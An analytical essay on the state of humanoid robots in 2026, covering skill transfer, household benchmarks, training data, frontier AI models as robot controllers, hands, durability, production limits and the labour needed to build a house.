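Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. At a third of human speed, it would do nearly seven hours of human work a day, or most of a shift. At a tenth, it would do only two, which might still be acceptable at home, where chores like laundry aren't urgent.

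They consider transfer the main bottleneck. In most demonstrations, a company has fine-tuned the robot for one task in one place. Physical Intelligence's robot, for example, turned a key in a lock, but it lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. A factory might accept this because its lock never changes, but the robot would be useless to a locksmith, who has to open unfamiliar locks.

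Poor transfer is also an economic problem. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, points out that conventional machines already do most of the single tasks that would justify so much training. The humanoids now at work mostly do jobs that vary too much for those machines but not too much for current AI. In May, its reporter watched a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse take about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. The maker, Galbot, said newer installations were twice as fast, but it still had to train the robot for about five minutes on each new product.

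### Has transfer improved since?

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence said that its π0.7 model could fold shirts with a robot for which it had no shirt-folding data, as quoted in ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with ‘Untrained’ Skills*. The model seems to recombine skills it learned separately, somewhat as a language model recombines pieces of text. In August, the start-up Generalist said that its latest model could do a new task after a single human demonstration. Skild AI soon made a similar claim for tasks of up to ten minutes, using one video as the demonstration.

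If these claims hold up for many kinds of tasks, much of the obstacle that Rivière and Denain describe would disappear. An electrician could demonstrate an unusual fitting once and leave the robot to do the other thirteen. But the evidence comes almost entirely from the companies' own videos and posts. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* finds almost no independent testing of the top American robot models.

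Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that changes of background are basically "solved", at least for his company. But he said it isn't clear that a current robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip could do the same with a backpack that has buckles.

### Household chores

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of 15 tasks in five events, such as opening doors, doing laundry and using simple tools. An eight-year-old could do most of them. Within about three and a half months, the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of the tasks. It claimed gold medals in three events and silver in the other two. Its robot also peeled an orange, but the company did not count this because the robot needed a tool that the rules didn't allow.

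Physical Intelligence's robots inserted a key and spread peanut butter guided only by cameras. This surprised Holson, who says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had expected such tasks to require a sense of force.

"Beat it" overstates the result, though. The robots succeeded an average of 52 percent of the time on these tasks, and took four to ten times as long as a person on nearly all of them. If a chore consisted of four such tasks in a row, a robot with a 52 percent chance at each would finish it about 7 percent of the time. Holson published a harder set in January 2026, which includes hammering a nail, making a bed and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could not find anyone who had announced a solution to any of them.

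A more widely quoted figure, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), is that robots fail at about 88 percent of household tasks. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, traces it to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark built around 1,000 realistic household activities, on which the best team completed 12.4 percent of tasks in full. BEHAVIOR-1K runs in simulation, so the 88 percent describes how the best team's software performed with a simulated robot, not in people's homes. It also counts a task as a failure even if the robot did most of it.

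The AI Index contrasts this with RLBench, where the best method succeeded 89.4 percent of the time. The gap between the two scores mostly reflects the difference between short, tidy tasks and long, complicated ones. It doesn't measure the difference between a laboratory and a home, because RLBench is also a simulation.

Among chores, laundry has the most evidence of how robots perform in paid work. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, succeeding 99.4 percent of the time at roughly 60 percent of human speed. DYNA's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Napkins and towels are flat and uniform, and small folding errors matter little, which probably explains why the napkin success rate is so much higher than the 75 percent Physical Intelligence reports for harder items such as jeans.

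In February 2026 Physical Intelligence put its π0.6 model to work in a commercial laundry, where the robot ran by itself 92 percent of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). This figure measures time rather than successful attempts, so it is not a measure of reliability. At that rate, a person would have to step in for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If robots never needed help at the same time, one person could look after about 12 of them, so the labour saving could be large even though each robot still needs help every day.

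### Running and manipulation

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. A year earlier, the fastest robot had taken more than 20 seconds. Robots have improved far more slowly at handling objects, which is difficult for different reasons than running is.

The main difference is how predictable the surroundings are. A running robot has to predict what its own body will do on a hard surface. Brian Machado, chief executive of Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI about dancing robots that "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each behave differently when a robot picks them up, and the bag changes shape as the fingers close, so the robot has to keep watching and adjusting its grip.

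This kind of correction has also been hard for general AI models. In one experiment, Anthropic asked people and its Claude models to use robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. With some practice, people learned to nudge the ball gently, notice when it went off course and adjust the next nudge. Claude could get the robot behind the ball and knock it in the right direction, but controlled the ball poorly.

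The sprint didn't require all the skills of an ordinary runner. The robots had not learned to stop, so they ran into a barrier at the end, and one caught fire. Although a robot's speed over 100 metres is good evidence about its motors and balance, we can learn almost nothing from it about whether the robot can fit a socket.

### Where the data could come from

Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a "100,000-year" data gap, since a person would need roughly that long to read the text used to train a large language model. By comparison, Chen and colleagues' demonstrations on real robots total about 18 hours.

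Some companies are trying to close the gap by collecting more data. Maniformer, a Chinese company founded in February 2026, told ChinaTalk that it already had more than a million hours of real-world data, or about 114 years. It pays people about $12 per usable hour to do housework with special grippers and rejects much of what they send in. At that price, 100,000 years of data would cost about $10.5 billion. Rintamaki's *The One Nine Thesis* puts the price of high-quality data at $40 to $60 an hour, which would raise the total to $35 billion to $53 billion. The comparison is loose, because an hour of reading and an hour of folding laundry don't contain the same amount of useful information. Still, these estimates suggest that cost alone doesn't rule out this approach.

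Rintamaki thinks a company that relies on paid demonstrations alone is doomed. Robots may need even more data than language models did, because real cups differ in shape, wear and lighting, while the word "cup" is always the same. He would combine demonstrations with simulation, internet video and first-person recordings of people at work. For example, 1X, which makes a household humanoid, trained a model with 900 hours of first-person video and only 70 hours of teleoperation.

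Simulation is attractive because a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once. One entrepreneur at the Austin conference predicted that none of the companies collecting data would exist a year later. But developers have to model friction, weight and contact correctly for every object. That is manageable for a foot on a floor but much harder for a cable in a wall, so simulation is least accurate for the tasks where robots most need practice.

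Video of people is plentiful, but it doesn't record how hard a hand is gripping, and human hands differ from robot grippers. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that robot models gain the ability to learn from human video as they scale up. If so, video may complement robot data more than replace it, since a model would need a lot of robot experience before the video became useful.

Goldberg hopes that conventional engineering can make up for some of the missing data. In Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw*, he describes conventional methods as reliable but unable to generalise, and VLAs as able to generalise but not yet reliable. He thinks code written by AI could bridge the two. Robots that are reliable enough to do paid work can also record data as they work. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day would need about 12 years to record 100,000 years of experience, and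 a fleet of 100,000 would need a little over a year. But somebody would first have to build and sell the fleet, and the data would be concentrated on whatever the robots were already good at.

Nobody knows how much data robots need. Physical Intelligence's comparison of two models shows that robot data helps a great deal, but it doesn't show that robots need as much of it as language models need text. If robots really can learn a task from one demonstration, they may already need little data for each new task.

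### General AI models as robot controllers

The data gap would matter less if general AI models could control robots without special training. *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that new frontier models don't usually improve robots much, because the small language models inside VLAs already understand instructions and recognise objects well enough. But above some level of ability, it argues, a frontier model might control a robot directly or find much better ways to train one. Forecasts based on past progress in robot models would then underestimate how fast robots will improve.

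The most striking evidence for this comes from RoboDojo, which has 42 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. The tasks cover five abilities. In "open" tasks, for instance, the robot has to use familiar skills for a goal that wasn't in the training data. Chen and colleagues trained 30 specialised policies on about 20 hours of demonstrations and compared them with three expert teleoperators, who controlled the same simulated arms. The table shows success rates in July 2026.

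| Ability | Tasks | Best specialised policy | Human teleoperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to new scenes and objects | 12 | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 8 | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8 | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 6 | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Open tasks | 8 | 1.7% | 79.8% |

No policy was best at everything, and the best overall policy averaged 8.8 percent, against 76 percent for the teleoperators. A cluttered table and different lighting made most policies fail. Counting partial successes, the best overall policy scored 22 out of 100 on the generalisation tasks in familiar scenes, but less than 2 when the scene changed.

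Chen and colleagues also set 18 tasks for real robots. The best policy, Physical Intelligence's older π0.5, succeeded in 12.8 percent of attempts. Teleoperators succeeded every time, so the robots' arms and grippers were good enough and the failures came from the policies. Ten policies each made ten attempts to insert a charger, and all 100 attempts failed.

In the autumn a general model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, briefly took first place on the simulated tasks. In November another, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, reached 64.9 percent at its highest effort setting, ChinaTalk reports. That is over seven times the best specialised result from July and not far below the human teleoperators. Anthropic says in its announcement, quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi, that Fable 5.2 is much better at controlling robots than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. Anthropic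 also says that the model beat "most" systems built specifically for robots, which suggests that at least one of them did as well or better.

ChinaTalk found that speakers and students at the conference were joking darkly about losing their jobs. News also came out that OpenAI had dissolved its robotics team. The jokes may turn out to be right, but the 64.9 percent figure leaves out several things that matter for physical work.

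Astra's total score on RoboDojo doesn't show how precise the model is. Each of the five abilities counts for a fifth of the total, so a model that failed every precision task could still score 80 percent. Understanding Robots found that Astra was excellent at tasks that need some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with delicate movements. The strongest specialised models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. RoboDojo has since listed the two kinds of system separately on its leaderboard.

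It also doesn't show what would happen on a real robot. Chen and colleagues deliberately did not match the simulated tasks to the real ones, so we can't use RoboDojo to calculate how much worse a model performs outside the simulation. The drop is probably largest in tasks with a lot of contact, where simulations are least accurate.

Results were worse in a second simulated test, which the research firm Artificial Analysis ran in November. Nine general models each controlled a virtual humanoid with three-fingered hands by writing and running code, while separate software kept the robot balanced. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 attempts, and Fable 5.2 came second. All nine models could steer the robot through a warehouse, and GPT-6.2 Astra could play a toy piano. But Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that none of them got any laundry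 into the washing machine, and that in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. The robot could lift a box only by squeezing it between its palms. When the researchers made a dish breakable and told the models it was fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once.

Both tests used current frontier models, so the age of the models can't explain the difference. The task is a more likely reason. RoboDojo's robot works at a table with two simple arms, while the humanoid has to walk to the object, bend down and close several fingers around it.

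Speed and cost also matter. Real objects keep moving while a model computes its next action, whereas a simulation can be paused. Robocurve, a start-up that tests AI on physical robots, had Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, the median attempt took 16.6 minutes, and the AI cost $164 per attempt. Robocurve then let Astra set the speed of movements and send several commands at once, much like the action chunks of a VLA. Astra then succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes and a cost of about $13 per attempt. The model hadn't changed, so some of the slowness of general models may be easy to fix, but $13 is still expensive for such a simple task.

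General and specialised models can also work together. In July Anthropic tested language models as supervisors that could reject a VLA's movements. Earlier models interfered so badly that the VLA lost most of its usefulness. With the best newer ones, the pair did only slightly worse than the VLA alone. The strongest supervisors did help on tasks that the VLA couldn't do by itself. This arrangement would suit the electrician's job, where a slow model could work out which cable is damaged and a fast one could control the fingers.

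Rintamaki predicted in early 2026 that robots would reach human speed and 90 percent reliability at general manipulation by the end of the year. The results from November make this look very unlikely. It would also be hard to confirm, because tests on real robots involve few attempts. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that if a robot succeeds in 90 percent of 70 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 96 percent. By the same method, Astra's ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 69 percent.

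Trades such as wiring need a success rate far above 90 percent. To be reasonably confident that a robot succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, a tester would have to see about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. When the start-up Pantograph tested Astra and Fable 5.1 on six robots, 160 attempts took a day and a half. At that rate, 3,000 attempts at just one task would take four weeks.

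## Robot bodies and how many can be built

RoboDojo's teleoperators showed that two arms with simple grippers are enough for short jobs at a table. A robot electrician would have to climb stairs, feel its way along cables it can't see, work safely near the people who live in the house, and keep going all day. Manufacturers would also have to build a great many of these robots before they made much difference to how houses get wired.

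In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, of the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree about whether brains or bodies are holding robots back. Cotra thinks brains are more likely the obstacle, as she believes they were for self-driving cars. Lee doubts that current robot bodies can handle objects nearly as well as the human body can. He also points to energy efficiency, reliability and the cost of repairs.

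### Hands

Most robot hands are grippers with two parallel fingers that open and close, a design that dates from the mid-1960s. A human hand has roughly 20 to 27 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. Robot hands with jointed fingers usually have far fewer, because many of their joints can't move separately. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

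1X now claims to have solved this problem for its household humanoid, NEO. *NEO's Hands* (1X, 2026) describes a hand with 22 degrees of freedom in the fingers and palm and three more at the wrist. Motors in the forearm move the fingers by pulling on tendons. Many robot hands use gear ratios of 100:1 or 200:1, and friction in such gears makes contact forces hard to detect at the motor. 1X uses ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1, so a push on a finger moves the motor, which lets the hand measure the push. A skin over the fingers measures pressure, the location of contact and sideways pull, which shows when an object is starting to slip.

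1X says the hand matches or exceeds human performance in fine manipulation and can plug in a USB-C charger and pick up coins, among other tasks. But 1X gives no success rates and does not say whether a person was controlling it, though this second omission matters little for judging the hand alone.

### Does a robot need to feel?

Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that developers are collecting the wrong data. In 2025 the US companies Tesla and Figure AI said they would train their humanoids on video of people doing everyday tasks. The idea was that learning from huge amounts of data had worked for speech, images and text, so it should also work for dexterity.

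Brooks replies that those successes relied on signals that engineers already knew how to capture and prepare. In speech recognition, for example, software usually first cuts the raw sound into short frames and splits it into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of decades of work on which parts of a voice a telephone listener needs. Engineers have no such tradition for touch, and no established way to record what a hand feels, send it somewhere else and play it back.

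He then argues that people depend on touch far more than they realise. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

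Touch made the task much faster in this experiment, but she still lit the match without it. She had also handled objects with touch all her life, while a robot could learn without it from the start. One of Brooks's readers made a similar objection, suggesting that infrared, ultrasound and other sensors could supply the missing information, much as lidar makes up for the limits of cameras in self-driving cars. Brooks replied that he had nothing against adding sensors and was claiming only that ordinary cameras would not be enough. He therefore disagrees less with people who want to add other sensors than his title suggests.

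Some evidence counts against even the narrower claim. About three months after the essay, Physical Intelligence's camera-guided robots managed to turn a key, though they were unreliable and had probably trained on the same lock. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) cites the company's precise work with simple grippers as a case of software making up for limited hardware.

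Brooks's case is strongest when the robot can't see what it is doing. His example is reaching into a pocket of a bag and picking out the right object by feel. An electrician with her arm in a wall cavity also has to work by feel, and a robot doing her job would not be helped by better cameras on its head. A small camera in its hand might help, and Brooks himself expects future robots to have "eyes in their hands".

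Another option is to change the objects robots handle. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps if we redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. This would be easier in a new factory than in an old house.

If 1X's skin works as described, robots have fewer problems with sensors than they did when Brooks wrote, but they still lack touch data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has tried collecting it with a glove that holds a robot hand about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements, and its touch sensors record the contact. Brooks likes this approach but expects progress to be slow. He thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, based on his rule of thumb for how long laboratory demonstrations take to become products. His own company sells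 wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

### Strength and stamina

Robots can already produce large forces for short periods. *EngineAI taking orders for 'worker robot'*, from the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission, reports the Chinese company's claim that its 75-kilogram T800 robot is stronger than most adult workers, with a peak joint torque of 450 newton-metres. But that peak is for brief movements such as jump kicks, and lifting boxes all day requires sustained force.

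Heat is one reason the difference matters. A year or two ago, Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, could carry a box weighing a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it overheated and had to rest for at least half an hour. Understanding AI quotes Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who says the improved version can work for five to 15 minutes and then needs ten minutes of rest. At that rate, it could work for at most 8 to 14 hours a day, even with unlimited power. The G1 is a cheap robot, and other designs may cope better with heat.

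Batteries also limit the working day. At an industry summit in September 2026, Humanoid.guide (2026) noted that most prototypes run for two to four hours, while factory operators want shifts of eight to twelve hours, two or three in a row. Fast charging could solve much of this. The repair site iFixit lists NEO with an 842 watt-hour battery that lasts four hours and needs six minutes of charging per hour of use. If those figures hold, NEO could alternate four hours of work with 24 minutes of charging, running for almost 22 hours a day. These are specifications, though, and the battery may not last four hours during heavy work.

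### Working near people

A legged robot can hurt someone by falling over. Brooks explains that current humanoids keep their balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors. If the robot falls anyway, its legs can swing fast enough to injure anyone they hit. Larger humanoids are more dangerous than small ones because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, so its limbs carry eight times the energy at the same speed. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

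The US company Agility Robotics keeps its working humanoids in enclosures. It plans to use them outside enclosures once they can slow down or stop when a person comes near. Stopping is harder for a legged robot than for most machines, because the robot collapses if its motors lose power. 1X has instead made its NEO robot light and soft, but it still excludes families with young children from its home tests.

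A robot on a wheeled base stays upright without power, which avoids most of the danger. Wheeled robots are also cheaper, but they can't climb stairs, which an electrician does in most houses. Brooks predicts that within fifteen years most "humanoids" will have wheels, and many will have grippers instead of fingers.

### Wear, repair and price

A human body can work for decades and heals its own small injuries. The usual measure of a machine's durability is its mean time between failures, but hardly any maker of humanoids publishes this figure, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Milestone Tracker (2026)*. The tracker also claims that the hands on XPeng's humanoid wore out after a month in the company's own factory.

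The best public account of robot durability comes from a manufacturer, Figure AI. Its *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes robots that loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a car plant in over 1,250 hours of running time. The forearm, which had tightly packed electronics and problems with heat, failed most often, and Figure AI redesigned the wrist for its next model. The company's targets were over 99 percent correct placement and no human interventions per shift, but it does not report whether the robots met them or how often they broke down. At 20 hours a day, 1,250 hours is also only about two months of work, so faults that develop slowly might not have appeared. At Agility, for example, a circuit board in some robots' legs gradually bent over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable and the robot fell.

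A humanoid is hard to make durable because it has many parts that can fail. Suppose it has 40 joints and each fails once in 10,000 hours on average. A joint will then fail about every 250 hours, or every 12 or 13 days if the robot works 20 hours a day.

According to the specifications on iFixit, NEO's joint drives last two million cycles at normal load and 100,000 at three times that load, and the replacement service takes one day. A joint that moved every five seconds for 20 hours a day would reach two million cycles in about four and a half months at normal load, or 100,000 in a week at the higher load. Whether these lifetimes are acceptable depends on what a replacement costs.

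Prices for humanoid robots vary widely. 1X sells NEO for $20,000 or rents it for $499 a month, while Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a humanoid costs roughly $200,000 today and will still cost $50,000 in 2050. Prices may differ partly because makers can sell to early customers at a loss. A robot's purchase price has also historically been well under half the total cost of putting it to work.

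To compare these prices with wages, we need to know how much work a robot does. With the speeds and 20-hour workday that Rivière and Denain describe, a robot three times slower than a person does about 6.7 human-hours of work a day, and one ten times slower does 2. The table shows the purchase price per human-hour of work if the robot works every day until it wears out.

| Price and working life | Three times slower | Ten times slower |
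|---|---|---|
| $20,000, one year | $8 | $27 |
| $20,000, five years | $1.60 | $5.50 |
| $200,000, one year | $82 | $274 |
| $200,000, five years | $16 | $55 |

Even with these figures doubled to allow for the other costs, a $20,000 robot that lasted five years would be much cheaper than a worker in a rich country, but a $200,000 robot that lasted one year would not. Makers publish their prices but not how long their robots last, so buyers can't yet tell which row applies.

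### How many humanoids factories make

Denain and Rivière estimate that factories produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipments, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). That year, factories also made about 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners.

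Production has grown fast in 2026, but research firms disagree on the total. The table compares three firms' counts of worldwide humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year, as reported in *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (WAM, 2026), *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (The Standard, 2026) and *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (Gasgoo, 2026). The doubling times are calculated from each firm's growth figure.

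| Research firm | Shipments, first half of 2026 | Compared with a year earlier | Doubling time | Shipments by AgiBot, the largest maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 3.7 times | 6.3 months | 8,400 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | Nearly 4 times | About 6 months | 9,700 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 5.3 times | 5 months | Over 8,600 |

Chinese industry groups give much higher numbers. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports an alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) quotes the head of a national industry body, who put the figure above 40,000. The groups may be using a broader definition of a humanoid. For all of 2026, Counterpoint expects shipments of over 50,000 and Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000.

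This is close to the six-month doubling time that Denain and Rivière found for 2022 to 2025. If it continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière warn against relying on this trend because doubling is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million. They add that most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so sales are weak evidence of demand for robots that do useful work.

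The second reason may be getting weaker. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses rose from about 50 percent of shipments a year earlier to more than 70 percent in early 2026. But "commercial" can include a lot of entertainment. AgiBot has over 300 robots performing and guiding visitors at a Chinese theme park, and 100 working as shopping guides in ASDA stores. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts think demand for humanoids lags behind the capacity to build them.

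### Gears and factories

If robots became useful enough for demand to be almost unlimited, the supply of parts would then limit how many could be built. Most parts are plentiful. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, which are sets of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, and a reducer trades speed for torque so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

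To find the limit that each part sets, Denain and Rivière divide its annual production by the number that each robot needs.

| Reducer | Typical joint | Made per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thigh | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbow | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrist | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The limit is therefore about 500,000 humanoids a year, or roughly 30 times production in 2025. The practical limit is lower, because the calculation assigns every reducer in the world to humanoids, and other machines need them too. If production kept doubling every six months from 50,000 or 60,000 in 2026, it would pass 500,000 in 2028.

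Better hands could lower the limit. The calculation assumes a fairly simple robot. Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and a design like that could triple the number of reducers per robot. Tendon-driven hands such as 1X's may need fewer reducers because their gear ratios are low, but 1X claims capacity for only 10,000 hands this year, enough for 5,000 robots.

Reducer production can grow, however. The parts must be accurate to micrometres, but unlike computer chips they don't require clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand rises suddenly.

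A new factory takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 if cost doesn't matter, and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. XPeng says its new line automates more than 80 percent of its core processes, but TechNode's *XPeng puts humanoid robot production line into operation* (2026) cautions that the efficiency and cost of mass production remain unproven.

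### A sudden rise in demand

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They first estimate later production from historical cases such as the Second World War, when annual growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. A similar acceleration would bring production to between 10 and 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

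Their second estimate, based on parts and factories, is lower. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves only about two years of full-speed growth. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck, especially with reducers, and probably robots with simple hands. The second estimate is more convincing because it identifies what would slow production. Wartime production is a weaker guide because governments could order whole industries to switch products. Both estimates leave out robots that help build more robots.

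Market researchers expect much less. Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million humanoids for 2030 and IDC forecasts over 750,000, so neither seems to assume such a jump in demand.

### How many workers the robots could equal

Robots don't take weekends off. At 20 hours a day, a robot three times slower than a person does about 47 human-hours of work in a seven-day week, or as much as 1.17 people who work 40 hours. One that is ten times slower does 14 human-hours, or as much as 0.35 people. If *N* is the number of robots, *H* their hours per day and *s* how many times slower than a person they are, then

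worker-equivalents = *N* × (7*H*/*s*) / 40.

About 53.5 million US workers, or 36 percent, have jobs that need at least "medium" strength, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. The table compares each level of worldwide robot production with this US workforce.

| Humanoids made in a year | Worker-equivalents, three times slower | Worker-equivalents, ten times slower | Share of 53.5 million US workers |
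|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 (2025) | 19,000 | 5,600 | 0.01–0.03% |
| 60,000 (a forecast for 2026) | 70,000 | 21,000 | 0.04–0.13% |
| 500,000 (current reducer limit) | 583,000 | 175,000 | 0.3–1.1% |
| 3 million (achievable by end of 2030) | 3.5 million | 1.05 million | 2–6.5% |
| 10 million (plausible by end of 2030) | 11.7 million | 3.5 million | 6.5–22% |

These are upper limits, which would be reached only if every robot could do the work it was given and never waited for a repair. Speed matters as much as production, since three million of the faster robots would do as much work as ten million of the slower ones.

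The table covers only one year's production, but the number of robots at work also depends on how long they last. If factories made 10 million a year and each lasted three years, about 30 million would eventually be in use. At a third of human speed, they would do the work of 35 million people, or about two thirds of that American workforce. If each lasted only a year, the fleet would stay at about 10 million and do the work of at most 12 million people.

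## Building a house without human workers

Building an ordinary detached house is a good test of whether humanoids can do a builder's work, because it needs so many different skills, from lifting roof trusses to setting tiles in straight lines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and Material Requirements for Construction of Private Single-family Houses* (1972) covers 250 American houses from the late 1960s, and the Bureau's staff visited an average of 17 contractors for each one. Each trade changes the site where the next one works. Pipes, cables and waterproofing disappear behind finished surfaces, where a mistake can stay hidden for years. Public inspectors have to approve the house, and it has to last for decades.

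Few people could pass this test alone. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a private checklist, defines AGI by what the median human can do. It includes making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture, but notes that the median human cannot build a house. A machine could therefore match the median person at everything and still fail this test, which requires the skills of a crew of specialists.

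There is already demand for automated construction. The Home Builders Institute's *Construction Labor Market Report* (2025) estimates that the US shortage of skilled building labour costs $10.8 billion a year. Construction has also been slow to save labour by other means. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) cites estimates that the industry's productivity rose by only 10% between 1947 and 2010.

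### How many hours a house takes

The most detailed official count of the labour needed to build a house covers 1969, when the average new American house had 151 square metres of living space and took 1,337 hours of work on site. It took another 254 hours in contractors' offices and warehouses, and 1,925 hours in the industries that supplied materials and services.

The table shows the on-site hours beside newer cost shares from *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025), a report for the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), a trade association. The cost shares are based on only 41 usable responses from a sample of 4,000 builders. The hours are grouped by type of contractor, so they match the construction stages only roughly.

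| Stage | Share of construction cost, 2024 | On-site hours, 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Design, permits, fees | 7.6% | Not counted |
| Excavation and foundations | 10.5% | 118 |
| Framing | 16.6% | 226 |
| Outer walls, roofing, windows | 13.4% | 147 |
| Plumbing, heating, air conditioning | 12.6% | 116 |
| Wiring | 6.4% | 49 |
| Insulation and drywall | 4.9% | 72 |
| Other interior finishes | 19.2% | 150 |
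| Landscaping, driveway, cleaning | 6.5% | Not separate |
| General contractors' own crews | Not separate | 418 |
| Other | 2.3% | 39 |

The houses in Lynch's survey were larger, averaging 246 square metres. At the 1969 rate of 8.9 hours per square metre, such a house would take about 2,200 hours on site. This assumes productivity has not changed, which seems reasonable given Potter's figures. Vernon's 2023 blog post *Rapid Construction Techniques* gives a range of 1,500 to 5,000 hours for a modern house.

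In 1969, builders who completed at least 200 houses a year used 44 percent fewer labour hours per square metre than those who completed fewer than 50. A robot crew that needs less labour than a small builder might therefore still need at least as much as a large one.

Most of the work of building a house happens off-site. NAHB's *Building 1,000 Homes Packs an Economic Punch* (2020) estimates that building 1,000 single-family homes creates 2,900 full-time jobs across all industries. Each job is a year of full-time work, according to ForConstructionPros' *How Much Building 1,000 Homes Means to the US Economy*, so one house takes about 6,000 hours. Scaling up the 1969 total for a larger house gives nearly the same figure, though the two counts may not cover the same industries.

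### From the drawings to the frame

Design is digital work, and architects and engineers account for only 1.5 percent of construction costs. AI can draft plans, though in the Remote Labor Index its drawings of the same building were sometimes inconsistent. It can also fill in a permit application, but a public authority still decides whether to grant the permit, and someone has to be liable if the design is unsafe.

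Next, someone has to mark the plan on the ground. Layout robots drive across a concrete floor and print lines where the walls will stand. In a vendor's case study from BuildOps, a drywall contractor calculated that two workers would need 348 hours each to mark out 7,800 square metres of floor by hand. With HP's SitePrint robot, one worker needed 44 hours, or 94 percent less labour. The total cost fell by only 61 percent because of the robot's rental and usage fees. At the same rates, laying out a 246-square-metre house would take about 22 hours by hand and less than two with the robot, which would save about one percent of the labour needed to build the house.

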